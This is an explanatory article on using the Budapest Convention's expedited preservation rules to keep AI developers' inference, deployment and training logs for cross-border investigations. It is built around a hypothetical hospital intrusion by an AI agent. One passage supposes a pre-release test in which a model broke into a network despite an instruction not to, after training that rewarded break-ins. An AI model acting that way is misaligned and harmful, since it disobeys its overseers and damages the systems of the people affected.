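# Preserving AI developers' logs across borders: the Budapest Convention's expedited preservation rules as a model

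## Which AI logs might investigators need, and how do they get lost?

The Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, is a Council of Europe treaty under which states help each other investigate crimes that involve computers. The Council of Europe is an organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union. According to its *Milestones*, the convention opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* describes the treaty as open to any country ready to implement it, if the existing Parties (the states that the convention binds) agree. The United States joined in 2006. At least 82 states are now Parties. The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil, but not China.

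Under the Budapest Convention, a state that plans to formally request computer records from another country can ask that country to make sure nobody deletes or alters them in the meantime. The convention allows this because electronic records vanish quickly and legal assistance between governments is slow. AI companies' records raise the same difficulty, because many are short-lived and a person in one country may use a model that runs in a second country to harm someone in a third. It is an open question whether the convention's method could keep those records available. No government appears to have officially proposed using the convention for this purpose, and its drafters in 2001 did not have AI companies in mind.

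Retention, preservation and disclosure are separate acts. Suppose a shop's security camera films all day, and its recorder keeps thirty days of footage before recording over the oldest. That is retention, and it happens whether or not anyone has committed a crime. A detective investigating a robbery across the street then asks the owner to save Tuesday's footage from six to seven in the evening. The owner preserves it by copying that hour to a disk, but the detective still hasn't seen it. Disclosure happens when the detective returns with a warrant and the owner hands over the disk. Preservation only works on data that exists at the time of the request, so the request would have achieved nothing if the shop had no camera or the recorder had already recorded over Tuesday's footage.

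AI companies already handle such requests. Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) says its US company will preserve a user's data for up to 90 days when a government agency makes a valid request, and for another 90 days on a further request. OpenAI warns that it may not keep the records without such a request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in its report on government requests that a preservation request does not itself oblige the company to disclose any data.

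### What the logs record

Suppose an intruder has used an AI agent, a model that can operate software tools on its own, to break into a hospital's network. Three kinds of log could be relevant to the case.

Inference logs are records of a model's use. One entry might give an account number, a time of 02:14, a prompt telling the agent to look for a way into a named server, the command the agent then ran, and the server's reply. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs are similar. According to its developer documentation, they may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automated programs that look for misuse. An entry like the one above could prove which account gave the instruction and what the agent did, but not who was using the account, since accounts can be stolen or shared. To identify that person, investigators would also need names, email addresses, payment details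 and connection records.

A single log entry may look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, head of product policy at OpenAI. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from a system administrator. The pattern only appears when someone reads the conversations together, so an investigator who gets the last day's logs but not the previous month's may miss it.

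Deployment logs record which model version ran where and under what conditions. In the hospital case, one entry might show that an engineer switched a region's servers to a new version on 1 March, with internet access turned on and the filter for hacking requests set to raise alerts but not block requests. A second entry might show that the filter raised an alert at 02:15 and that an employee closed it at 08:40 without taking action. Such entries could establish which safeguards were running and whether anyone at the company had a warning. Deployment logs also help experts check the inference logs. Developers replace models often, and testing whether the agent would have behaved as the inference logs suggest requires the same version with the same settings.

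Training logs date from earlier, when the developer was making the model. They include inventories of the training data, the settings of each run, measurements taken during training, and saved versions of the model. The hospital's lawyers might use a test result from six weeks before release, in which a particular saved version broke into a practice network despite an instruction not to. That could show that the developer had reason to expect the behaviour. The run settings might also help explain it, for instance by showing that the training rewarded the model for completing break-ins.

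The logs an investigator needs depend on who is under investigation. A case against the intruder can probably rest on inference logs and account details. A case about the developer's own conduct also needs the deployment and training logs, because prompts and outputs reveal little about what the company's staff saw or decided.

### Chatbot records in criminal cases

The cases on public record so far mostly concern what users typed. In Palm Beach County, Florida, a man told ChatGPT more than once that he meant to hurt a former girlfriend. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarises a police affidavit, which says that OpenAI alerted the FBI and the FBI told the local police. They identified the woman and found that the user had sent her anonymous messages. Police arrested him in May 2026 on charges of stalking and making electronic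 threats, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. The messages to the woman were already evidence of a threat, and according to the police, the ChatGPT conversations supported its credibility. Because OpenAI reported the man itself, the police did not have to find the chats before the company deleted them.

In a second case, investigators had prompts and wanted to identify the user who wrote them. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the warrant as the first known US federal warrant to require OpenAI to do this kind of reverse search. The search would have failed if OpenAI had not stored the prompts or had already deleted them.

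A Washington Post review, reported by TechSpot, found 12 public court cases over two years, including civil cases, in which chatbot conversations came up. The true number is probably higher, because much of what investigators and litigants collect never becomes public. Police often don't need the AI company's help, because the conversation may be on a phone they have seized. Seized devices are less useful for investigating agents, because an agent that works for hours on a company's servers may leave little record on its user's device.

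Government requests to OpenAI for user data have grown quickly. OpenAI counted 71 in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025, and the figures in its *Trust & transparency* for January to June 2026 add up to 794. Most of those 794 sought only non-content data, such as a user's name or email address. Another 146 sought content, meaning prompts and responses, and 28 were emergency requests. Part of the rise may be due to OpenAI having more users.

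Anthropic's numbers are much lower, but it counts preservation requests separately. Between July and December 2025 it received seven, covering 29 accounts, compared with two requests for content. So investigators are already asking AI companies to hold data before they have the legal papers to obtain it. Anthropic's report has no breakdown by country, so it is unclear how many of the seven began with an investigation abroad.

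### How the records disappear

Most losses are routine, and the most common cause is a deletion schedule. OpenAI publishes separate retention rules for its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, and for its chatbot, in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic also has separate rules for organizations, in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and for consumers, in *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic (2025) extended retention to five years for consumers who let the company train models on their chats. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, on every platform that offers them.

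| Service | Record | Retention period in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API | Stored conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI API | Fine-tuning jobs | Until the customer deletes them, with up to 30 days for the related abuse logs |
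| Claude for consumers | Chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude for consumers | Chats that the user allows for training | Five years |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |

Thirty days is not long for an investigation. If the intruder used an API on 1 March, the default logs would be gone by 31 March at the latest, and a hospital that noticed the break-in on 5 April would be too late. Both companies make exceptions. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs longer where the law requires it or where that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people, and Anthropic keeps data longer where it needs it to enforce its usage policy. These exceptions probably cover mostly conversations that the company has already noticed. If the misuse filters missed the intruder,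 nobody at the company has a reason to keep the logs longer, and outside investigators may need them most in such cases.

Users can also delete their chats, and a suspect has a clear motive to do so. A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A preservation request may still save the conversation if it arrives before the permanent deletion, which could happen sooner than 30 days. Some related data may outlast the chat. For example, a file saved separately to ChatGPT's library stays there until the user deletes it too.

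Zero data retention goes further, because the provider does not store the customer's prompts and outputs at all. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will keep neither once it has processed a request, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that when a US court ordered the company that year to keep user content for the newspaper's lawsuit, the order did not affect zero-retention customers because none of their content was stored. Investigators could still request account information, usage statistics and billing records, which OpenAI treats separately from customer content. These could show that the intruder's company had an account and used it heavily that night, but not what it asked the model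 to do.

A milder setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. Customers that want OpenAI to store their content in certain places, including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, must adopt either this setting or zero data retention. Their abuse monitoring logs will therefore generally hold no prompts or outputs, whichever country's police ask for them.

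The two companies diverged on this question in the summer of 2026. Anthropic defended its 30-day rule as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in a risk report that Axios quotes, and admitted that customers would dislike it. OpenAI introduced a system called Private Safety Processing, which uses automated checks to look for patterns across a customer's conversations. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected misuse. The logs an investigator needs may still exist, but only the customer can produce them in readable form, and that customer may be an innocent hospital or the suspect. OpenAI tells developers that it reserves the right to make particular models unavailable to a particular customer under zero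 retention when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. After giving the customer written notice, it may then keep and review the content that its classifiers flag.

All these rules concern customers' data, but a developer's own training and deployment logs are internal business records. Unless a law or contract sets how long they must be kept, that depends largely on engineering habits. Records are often lost because storage space is limited. Saved versions of a large model take up a lot of disk space, so engineers often keep the most recent few and overwrite the rest. Server logs commonly replace their oldest entries once the allotted space is full. The version of a model that ran during an incident may therefore be missing a few months later, even if no one meant to hide anything.

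Some of what an agent does never reaches a lasting log. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI's servers may hold encrypted intermediate results from processing a prompt on the machine that processed it, for no more than 24 hours. A response that the model prepares in the background stays on disk for roughly ten minutes if the customer has not chosen to store it. An agent can also write and run code inside a container, a temporary workspace with its own files. OpenAI deletes the container's data when the container expires or someone deletes it. In the hospital case, those files might include the intruder's attack program and whatever the agent copied from the network. Unless the agent or the customer's software saved them elsewhere while the container was running, only the surrounding conversation may be left when a request arrives the next morning.

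## How does a preservation request work, step by step?

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in Lisbon, and the company whose AI agent the intruder used is in California. The break-in happened at 02:14 on Monday 1 March 2027, and the company deletes every log entry exactly 30 days after recording it. A Portuguese prosecutor generally can't enforce an order against the company, but can ask US authorities for help, and they can use US law to make the company keep the logs.

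Several articles of the Budapest Convention govern what happens next. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces them with an explanatory report from 2001. The report explains what the drafters meant by each article and why they chose it, but it does not bind the Parties.

### The order to keep the logs

Portugal's request would achieve little if US law had no quick way to stop a company from deleting data. Article 16 therefore requires every Party to enable its authorities to order, or similarly obtain, the rapid preservation of specified data already stored on a computer system. A Party whose law has no preservation orders may instead use a search or a production order (an order to hand data over). The drafters still recommended creating a power to order preservation, because a company that receives an order can often act faster than officials can.

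The data can be of any type, and the drafters gave business and health records as examples. Article 16 applies especially to data that is vulnerable to loss. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this includes data that a business deletes after a certain time, as the Californian company does with its logs. The order must specify the data and be part of a particular criminal investigation, so an order to keep every customer's prompts from March would probably be too broad. The order covers data in the company's "possession or control", which can include logs that the company stores on someone else's servers.

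Preservation covers only existing data, so an order that arrives on 25 March does not require the company to record what the intruder types on 26 March. Separate articles cover the power to collect communications as they happen. The convention also does not require Parties to make companies build new systems for saving data that exists only for a moment.

An order may last as long as necessary, up to 90 days, and a Party may allow renewals. Parties must require the custodian to keep the preservation secret for a period that national law sets. An intruder who learned of the order could delete anything the investigators had not yet found. The drafters thought secrecy would also protect the privacy of the people the data concerns.

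The drafters expected that legitimate users could often go on using preserved data, but they left each Party to decide whether some cases call for "freezing", which makes the data inaccessible. Unless the data were frozen, the company's engineers could keep searching the March logs to find out why their filter failed to block the intruder, as long as nobody altered or deleted the entries.

### Why the safeguards are lighter than for a search

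Article 15 subjects all the investigative powers in this part of the convention to safeguards for human rights, including proportionality. Depending on the power, these may include supervision by a court or another independent body. The drafters thought that interception clearly needed such supervision and that preservation needed less protection. A preservation order only requires the custodian to keep data it already lawfully has, and under the procedure the drafters preferred, no official reads the data until a later legal step. They added that an order may disrupt a legitimate business less than a police search of its premises, and do less damage to its reputation.

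Many states let their authorities preserve data without a court order, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *Assessment report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017). The Parties use this committee (T-CY) to review how the convention is applied. In Canada, for example, police can issue a preservation demand themselves if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has broken or will break a foreign state's law, that an authority in that state is investigating, and that the custodian has data that will assist the investigation. The demand lasts 90 days, and the police cannot renew it. To keep the data longer, they need a court order, which lasts another 90 days.

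The case for light safeguards depends on the custodian obeying the order. The drafters had in mind a reputable business. They warned that an untrustworthy custodian could ignore an order, and they considered search and seizure more secure in that situation. Similarly, under Article 29, a Party that receives a foreign request must promptly tell the requesting Party if it believes that preservation will not keep the data available or will endanger the secrecy of the investigation. The requesting Party then decides whether to take the risk or seek a more intrusive measure. The drafters gave the examples of a service provider controlled by a criminal group and one controlled by the suspect.

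In the hospital case, the AI company is a bystander as long as the prosecutor is investigating only the intruder. But if the prosecutor also suspects the company of a crime, for instance because an employee closed the filter's alert without doing anything, a preservation order would warn a suspect who controls the evidence. A large developer probably has too much to lose to destroy logs in defiance of a government order, but an individual employee with something to hide might do it. Seizing the logs would remove that risk, but US officials would first have to meet the full conditions for a search, and the logs may be deleted on their 30-day schedule before they can do so.

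### What the prosecutor has to write

Article 29 allows one Party to ask another to preserve data on the other's territory, and lists six things the request must state. The table shows how the Lisbon prosecutor might state them.

| Article 29 requires | The Lisbon prosecutor might write |
|---|---|
| The authority seeking preservation | Public prosecutor's office, Lisbon |
| The offence and a brief summary of the facts | Illegal access to a computer system. An AI agent entered a hospital's patient records server at 02:14 on 1 March 2027. |
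| The stored data and its relationship to the offence | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and connection records from 22 February to 2 March for the account behind a session number found on the server. They should show who instructed the agent and what it did. |
| Any available information that identifies the custodian or the location of the computer system | The company's name and its address in California |
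| Why preservation is necessary | The company deletes these logs after 30 days. |
| The intention to submit a request for mutual assistance | This office will request disclosure of the data. |

The drafters wanted the request to contain only the minimum the other state needs to act, because the prosecutor has to write it in a hurry. The fourth item covers only "available" information, so the prosecutor does not have to know which data centre holds the logs. The sixth item commits the requesting state to asking for the data later, so it cannot use Article 29 to have data kept just in case.

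Parties can use the Cybercrime Convention Committee's optional form, *Data Preservation Request under Articles 29 and 30 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2018), which consists largely of boxes to tick. The requesting party can tick "volatility of data" as the reason for urgency. It can tick a second box to request that nobody notify the customer, and a third to request a warning before the other party acts if that party's law requires notification. It can also ask the other party to confirm that the data is safe and to say how long it will be preserved and whether it will be destroyed afterwards.

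The form has a space for the time zone beside the start and end times. It matters in this case because 02:14 on 1 March in Lisbon was 18:14 on 28 February in California. A request for "the logs of 1 March" could miss the break-in if the company read the date in its own time zone.

Other parts of the form fit AI companies less well. The form divides data into subscriber information, traffic data and content data, and its annex has fields for internet addresses, email addresses and social network accounts. It has no field for a model version, an agent session or a safety filter's alerts. Prosecutors can describe these in the free-text boxes, but only if they know such records exist.

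### How the request reaches the right office

The prosecutor's request is ready on Thursday 25 March 2027, the day before Good Friday. If it went to an ordinary ministry mailbox, staff might not open it until the following week, when the logs would be a day or two from deletion.

Article 35 deals with this problem by requiring each Party to run a contact point with trained and equipped staff available at all hours. The contact point must help to provide technical advice, preserve data, collect evidence, locate suspects and explain its country's legal requirements, or do these things itself where national law allows. It must also be able to coordinate quickly with the authorities that handle mutual legal assistance and extradition. The Portuguese police could therefore use the same channel to ask what the United States will require in the later request for the logs themselves.

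The idea for the 24/7 contact points came from a similar network that the G8 countries created in 1998, according to *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024) by Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Most contact points belong to specialised cybercrime units in the police or the prosecution service. Portugal's, for example, is the national cybercrime unit of the Judicial Police. Some countries have two contact points, and a foreign authority can call either. The T-CY's secretariat sends the contact points a test message twice a year to check that they work and that their details are correct.

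Countries can place the contact point elsewhere. Cameroon chose its foreign ministry and its ministry of post and telecommunications, according to *Convention on Cybercrime*, a Dutch government page in the Treaty Database.

### When the other country may refuse

States often help with a foreign criminal case only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. This condition, called dual criminality, does not normally apply to preservation, partly because preservation intrudes so little. The drafters also noted that establishing dual criminality can take longer than the data lasts. Early in a case, investigators may know that someone broke into a computer but not what the intruder did there. If the requested Party waited for a full account, service providers that keep traffic data for only hours or days would have deleted the data by then.

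Under Article 29(4), a Party that requires dual criminality for disclosure may refuse a preservation request if it has reason to believe that this condition will not be met when the data is due to be disclosed. The Party must claim this exception through a formal reservation when it signs or joins the convention. The exception does not cover the offences defined in Articles 2 to 11 of the convention, such as illegal access, damage to data, and computer-related fraud.

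Germany, Austria, Greece, Israel and Chile are among the states that have made this reservation, while the Czech Republic withdrew its own in 2019. Japan's reservation, as reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, closely follows the treaty and concerns whether dual criminality will be met at the time of disclosure. Andorra's is stricter. For offences outside the convention's list, Andorra accepts a request only if dual criminality already exists when the request arrives.

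This would not affect the hospital case, since breaking into a computer system is illegal access under Article 2, but it could matter for newer offences. For example, a country might make it a crime to release a powerful AI model without a licence, then ask Germany to preserve a developer's records of such a release. If German law had no comparable crime, Germany could refuse, and the records might be lost before the two governments had finished discussing the request.

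Article 29(5) gives every Party two further grounds for refusal. A Party may refuse if it considers the offence political or connected with a political offence, or if it thinks that complying would probably harm its "sovereignty, security, *ordre public* or other essential interests". *Ordre public* roughly means the basic principles of a country's legal order. The drafters agreed that Parties could not add other grounds.

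Commercial secrecy is not on the list, so the Californian company could not block the request merely by saying that its logs contain trade secrets. The second ground can still be read broadly, because the requested Party judges for itself what its essential interests are. A government that sees its leading AI developer as a strategic asset might try to count that developer's training logs among those interests. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report, discussing the same ground in the convention's general rules on mutual assistance, says that states should keep refusals narrow and use them with restraint.

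### Following the connection to a third country

The intruder connected to the AI company through a VPN, a service that relays its customers' internet traffic and hides where it comes from. The VPN company is in Japan, and the Californian logs show only an internet address belonging to it. The VPN company's records could lead to the intruder, but suppose that it, too, deletes them after 30 days.

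Under an ordinary preservation order, investigators see none of the data, so they cannot tell that a second company holds part of the trail and is about to delete it. Article 17 therefore makes an exception for traffic data, meaning data about a communication's origin, destination, route, time, size or type. Each Party must ensure that its authorities can quickly obtain enough of this data to identify the other service providers involved and the path the communication took, while the prompts and outputs stay with the company.

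Article 17 also requires Parties to be able to preserve traffic data no matter how many providers handled the communication. It leaves the method to national law. Authorities could serve a separate order on each provider, but the drafters feared that this would be too slow. They suggested a single order covering every provider that investigators later identify, which officials would serve on each in turn. They also suggested that each provider notify the next one in the chain.

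Article 30 extends the arrangement across borders. While carrying out Portugal's request to preserve traffic data, the US authorities discover that a provider in Japan took part in transmitting the intruder's messages. They must quickly give Portugal enough traffic data to identify the VPN company and the path of the connection, and they may refuse only on the two grounds in Article 29(5). Portugal can then send a preservation request to Japan. If the trail had led back to a provider in Portugal, the prosecutor could have continued under Portuguese law. An exchange with an AI model may not always count as a communication for this purpose, but the intruder's VPN connection is close to what the drafters had in mind.

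### From preservation to disclosure

Article 16 limits a single domestic preservation order to 90 days, while Article 29 requires preservation at another Party's request to last at least 60 days. A Party that uses domestic orders to carry out foreign requests can therefore choose any length from 60 to 90 days, and then renew the order if its law allows.

The minimum period is meant to give the requesting Party time to prepare its formal request for the data. Once that request arrives, Article 29 requires the other Party to keep the data preserved until it decides on the request, however long that takes. Renewal is therefore more important than Article 16 suggests. If the formal request arrives on day 80 and the decision takes six months, a single 90-day order will expire long before the decision. A Party that does not allow renewals then needs another way to keep the data, such as a new order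 or a seized copy.

National rules vary more than one would expect from the treaty text. Governments reported the periods below to the Cybercrime Convention Committee by 2017, and some may have changed since.

| Party | First period | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 days | 90 days |
| United Kingdom | 90 days | Further periods of 90 days until investigators obtain the data |
| Romania | 60 days | 30 days |
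| Japan | 60 days | None, although providers that cooperate voluntarily may keep data longer |
| Türkiye | 40 days | Continues if the formal request arrives within the 40 days |
| Latvia | 30 days | Up to 90 days |
| Austria | No limit | Possible if the requesting state asks and keeping the data longer is proportionate |

Türkiye's 40-day preservation period is shorter than the treaty's minimum, and so is Latvia's first period unless the authorities extend it. Japan's 60-day period meets the minimum. But the committee concluded that periods under 90 days are "not practical" without at least one renewal, because a case may still be developing or a translation may take too long.

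Preservation does not give the prosecutor access to the logs. To obtain them, Portugal must send a request under Article 31 for the United States to search for, seize or disclose the data. This request is subject to the usual conditions and grounds for refusal in existing treaties and US law, which may include dual criminality. The United States could therefore preserve the logs without objection and later decline to hand them over.

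The drafters expected a formal request to take weeks or months. Article 31 requires a faster response when the data is especially vulnerable to loss, but this reason for speed is arguably weaker once the company has saved a copy. If the request succeeds, investigators can use the data in court, which the Council of Europe's *The 24/7 Network established under the Convention on Cybercrime* lists among the network's benefits.

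### The last safe day for each step

In the hospital case, the log entry from 02:14 would disappear in the early hours of 31 March, Lisbon time, so the last full day for saving it is 30 March. The table is based on three assumptions: everyone acts within a day or so, the United States and Japan apply the periods they reported in 2017, and each period starts when the company saves the data.

| Step | Date in the example | Last day on which it still saves the evidence |
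|---|---|---|
| Portugal sends its request to the United States | 25 March | 30 March, if the US authorities and the AI company act the same day |
| The AI company saves its logs | 25 March | 30 March |
| The United States tells Portugal about the VPN company | 26 March | 30 March, if Portugal, Japan and the VPN company all act the same day |
| The VPN company saves its connection records | 28 March | 30 March |
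| Japan receives the formal request for the VPN records | 14 May | 26 May |
| The United States receives the formal request for the AI logs | 10 June | 22 June, or 20 September if the United States has renewed the preservation by 22 June |

The Japanese deadline comes first, even though the VPN company saved its records three days after the AI company did. The VPN company's 60 days end on 27 May, and the AI company's 90 days end on 23 June. If the United States offered only the treaty's minimum of 60 days, the formal request for the AI logs would have to arrive by 23 May, and the request of 10 June would be too late. Missing one of these later deadlines could lose the data as permanently as missing 30 March, because the company's usual deletion rule applies again once preservation lapses, and by then the logs are far more than 30 days old.

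Most of the original 30 days passed before anyone used the convention. The hospital noticed the break-in on 15 March, two weeks after it happened, and the investigators needed until 25 March to find out whose model the intruder had used. That left five days for the US authorities to reach the company, and for the Japanese authorities to reach another company that nobody in Lisbon knew about yet.

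## How well has preservation worked in practice?

The prosecutor's plan in the hospital case depends on officials and companies in two other countries acting within five days. There are few good figures on how often this works, even though the Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004. The best evidence comes from the T-CY's 2012 review, its later follow-ups, and what the contact points tell each other at their annual meetings.

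### A power that many states had and few used

For its review, the T-CY sent a questionnaire to 33 Parties. Denmark and Iceland did not reply. Of the 31 that replied, 14, including Portugal and the United States, had a law specifically on preservation, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport d'évaluation* (2013). The other 17 relied on searches, seizures, production orders or similar general powers.

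The T-CY accepted these substitutes if they worked quickly and covered any crime, any data and any custodian, but they were often slow. A court might issue the necessary order within 24 hours or take weeks. Foreign requests faced further delay, because states without a preservation law often wanted a formal request for mutual legal assistance before they went to court. That requirement largely defeats the purpose of Article 29, which is to let a state have data preserved before it submits the formal request. The Lisbon prosecutor, with five days left, would have lost the logs if a judge had taken two weeks.

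The T-CY judged that 20 of the 31 Parties complied with Article 16, eight partly complied, and Armenia, Spain and Ukraine did not comply. The results for Article 29 were almost the same. Only 16 Parties fully complied with Article 30, under which the United States would tell Portugal about the Japanese VPN company. A state could pass with little experience. Albania passed on all four articles, although it had only begun to handle international requests in the second half of 2012 and some of its service providers lacked the technical means to preserve data.

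The Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) concluded that states greatly underused their preservation powers. It blamed unclear laws, complicated procedures, uncertainty about what the contact points were for, and investigators' inexperience. European police also had the easier option of requesting records that telecoms companies already had to keep. In 27 of the 32 Parties the T-CY listed, the law required these companies to store records of calls and internet connections, commonly for six months to a year. The T-CY thought authorities might make more than a thousand requests for these retained records for every preservation request. The United States had no such retention law, and its authorities issued thousands of preservation orders a year.

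This partly explains the low European numbers, and it suggests that AI cases would look more like the American ones. The EU directive behind many of the retention laws did not cover the content of communications, so it would not have saved prompts and outputs. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014. SIRIUS (2024), a joint project of Europol and Eurojust on electronic evidence, still listed the lack of an EU retention framework for law enforcement as a challenge. A European investigator who wants a company's AI logs may therefore have no retention law to rely on if nobody asks the company to preserve them in time.

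The T-CY recommended that Parties pass specific preservation laws even where their substitutes worked, and that these laws require custodians to keep orders confidential. It also recommended police training. It asked governments to tell all their national authorities that they could use the contact points in urgent cases, which suggests that many investigators had never heard of them.

The Council of Europe's *13th Plenary/Abridged meeting report* (2015) records that the committee adopted two more reports in June 2015, one on Parties that had missed the first review and one on what the Parties already reviewed had done since. The committee then prepared a supplement on Malta and Panama, which was on the agenda of the Council of Europe's *15th Plenary Meeting of the Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY)*. It has since moved on to other articles, and the Council of Europe's *T-CY assessments*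 (2025) lists no new round on preservation, so the committee's main review of these powers predates all the chatbots of today's AI companies.

National laws have since improved. By 2017, 20 states had told the Cybercrime Convention Committee that their law contained a specific preservation provision, including Spain, which had failed on every article five years earlier. But the committee found that Hungary, Mauritius and Türkiye still required a formal assistance request before preserving data or otherwise fell short of the convention.

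### How fast the contact points answer

On 7 June 2023 the Council of Europe tested whether the contact points could be reached at the email addresses and phone numbers in its directory. The Council of Europe's *2023 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2023) reports that 24 countries replied within 15 minutes, 42 within an hour and 61, about 90% of those tested, within a day. Those 61 took 1 hour and 37 minutes on average. The rest replied within 30 hours, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024).

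These are good results for a network of police units and ministries on several continents. A contact point that answers within a day would leave the Lisbon prosecutor four days for the remaining steps. But answering a test message only requires someone to be on duty. The test did not measure how long a contact point takes to find the right company, or how long the company then takes to save the data.

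The replies to the 2012 questionnaire give some idea of what can happen after the first answer. In Bulgaria, a message to the contact point was enough to get a preservation order within a day. In Cyprus, the contact point had to pass each foreign request to the justice ministry for checking, which the T-CY thought could cause delays. Romanian prosecutors first checked that the internet addresses in a request were right and that the provider still existed. If not, they asked the other country to correct the request. To avoid such corrections, Slovakia often contacted the US Department of Justice before sending a request, for instance to ask for a lesser-known provider's address or to find out whether the provider could preserve data at all. Investigators would probably need to do the same if an AI agent ran on the servers of a small start-up.

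Some countries use preservation far more than others. The table shows figures that national authorities reported to the T-CY in 2012 or at the network's meetings.

| Country | Year of report | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2012 | Thousands of domestic orders a year, and hundreds of international requests sent and received |
| Bulgaria | 2012 | Several domestic requests a week, and about one foreign request every two months |
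| Azerbaijan | 2012 | Four or five international requests a year |
| Lithuania | 2012 | No international requests sent or received |
| Czech Republic | 2023 | More than 400 requests sent and 50 received in 2022 |
| Hungary | 2023 | About 100 requests a year through the network |

The Czech Republic sends eight times as many requests as it receives, probably because the large online companies are elsewhere. Hungary sends most of its requests to the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Requests for AI logs would probably be even more concentrated on the United States. But American officials reported at the Council of Europe's *2022 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2022) that the United States used to receive far more requests than it sent but now sends more than it receives. Romania's contact point said most of the requests it gets come from the United States.

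Staffing also varies by country. Denmark's contact point has 15 employees, including seven police officers and two specialists in searching public sources. Estonia added its contact point to an existing office for international police cooperation at no extra cost, and calls in computer experts only when needed. The Council of Europe advises new members to assign dedicated staff with backup. Serbia adopted the standard request forms in 2022.

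### Asking the company directly

Many investigators send preservation requests directly to the company instead of going through the other government. Norway told the T-CY in 2012 that its police sent most of their requests to a few multinationals such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft, some of which had teams on call to handle them. Norwegian officials suspected that the companies cooperated because the convention would let governments compel them anyway. If so, Article 29 may help preserve data even when nobody formally uses it, and the network's figures would understate its effect.

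Requesting preservation can be very simple. TikTok's representative told the 2024 meeting that the company will preserve data without a court order if the head of a police unit sends a signed letter in English. Google accepts preservation requests by email or through its online system for law enforcement, though investigators first have to work out whether to address its Irish or its American company. Google also develops the Gemini models, so at least one leading AI developer already has a working channel for foreign police, though it is unclear which Gemini logs such a request would preserve.

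Other companies use Kodex, a shared portal that verifies police agencies before they can submit requests. Its representative reported more than 10,000 verified agencies in 120 countries. Ghana's contact point, which uses the portal often, complained that registration had taken a few months. At that pace, an agency that first registers after an incident would be too late to preserve logs that are deleted after 30 days.

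Direct requests depend on the company's goodwill, unless a law in the investigators' own country binds it. The T-CY's cloud evidence experts therefore suggested that the Parties consider rules for sending preservation requests directly to providers abroad, as Digital Watch's *Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) recommendation on criminal justice access to electronic evidence* reports. If a company declines, the investigators have lost some days and still need to make a request under Article 29.

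### The American rule

Most foreign requests for AI logs would fall under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the United States Code, which applies to companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services. When a government agency asks, the company must take all necessary steps to preserve the records and other evidence in its possession until the agency obtains a court order or other legal process. It must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 days if the agency asks again.

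Any law enforcement officer can make the request without a judge's approval. The statute does not require the officer to show grounds for suspicion, which some lawyers consider unconstitutional. Only American federal, state and local agencies can use the rule, so the Portuguese police would send their request to the US contact point, the Department of Justice section that specialises in computer crime, and its staff would make the request to the company.

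It would be hard to design a faster rule, but American officials told the T-CY about two weaknesses. The first is that investigators usually learn nothing about the account, not even whether it exists, because the law forbids the company to disclose this without further legal process. In the hospital case, the prosecutor could spend months on a formal request and then discover that the session number led to an empty account. The T-CY's standard form lets a Party ask for confirmation that the data is safe, but an American company may not be allowed to say much in reply.

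The other weakness is that the company may tell its customer about the request. The American officials say most large providers keep it secret, but section 2703(f) does not oblige providers to do so. The T-CY still graded the United States as fully compliant, although the convention requires secrecy.

Little is known about how often investigators use the rule on AI companies. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, whereas American authorities reported in 2012 that they issued thousands of orders a year across all providers. OpenAI does not publish a separate count of preservation requests. Anthropic's low number may mean that investigators rarely need AI logs or have not yet thought to ask for them. Anthropic received even fewer requests for content in the same period, so there is little sign that investigators are skipping preservation and going straight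 to disclosure.

### Saved data and slow paperwork

Preservation takes days at most when it goes well, but the formal request that has to follow is much slower. The T-CY's review of mutual legal assistance found that replies took between six and 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a law firm's summary of the Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014). Some countries are faster. Armenia reported in the Council of Europe's *Follow up to the Assessment Report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017) that it normally carries out ordinary requests within two months.

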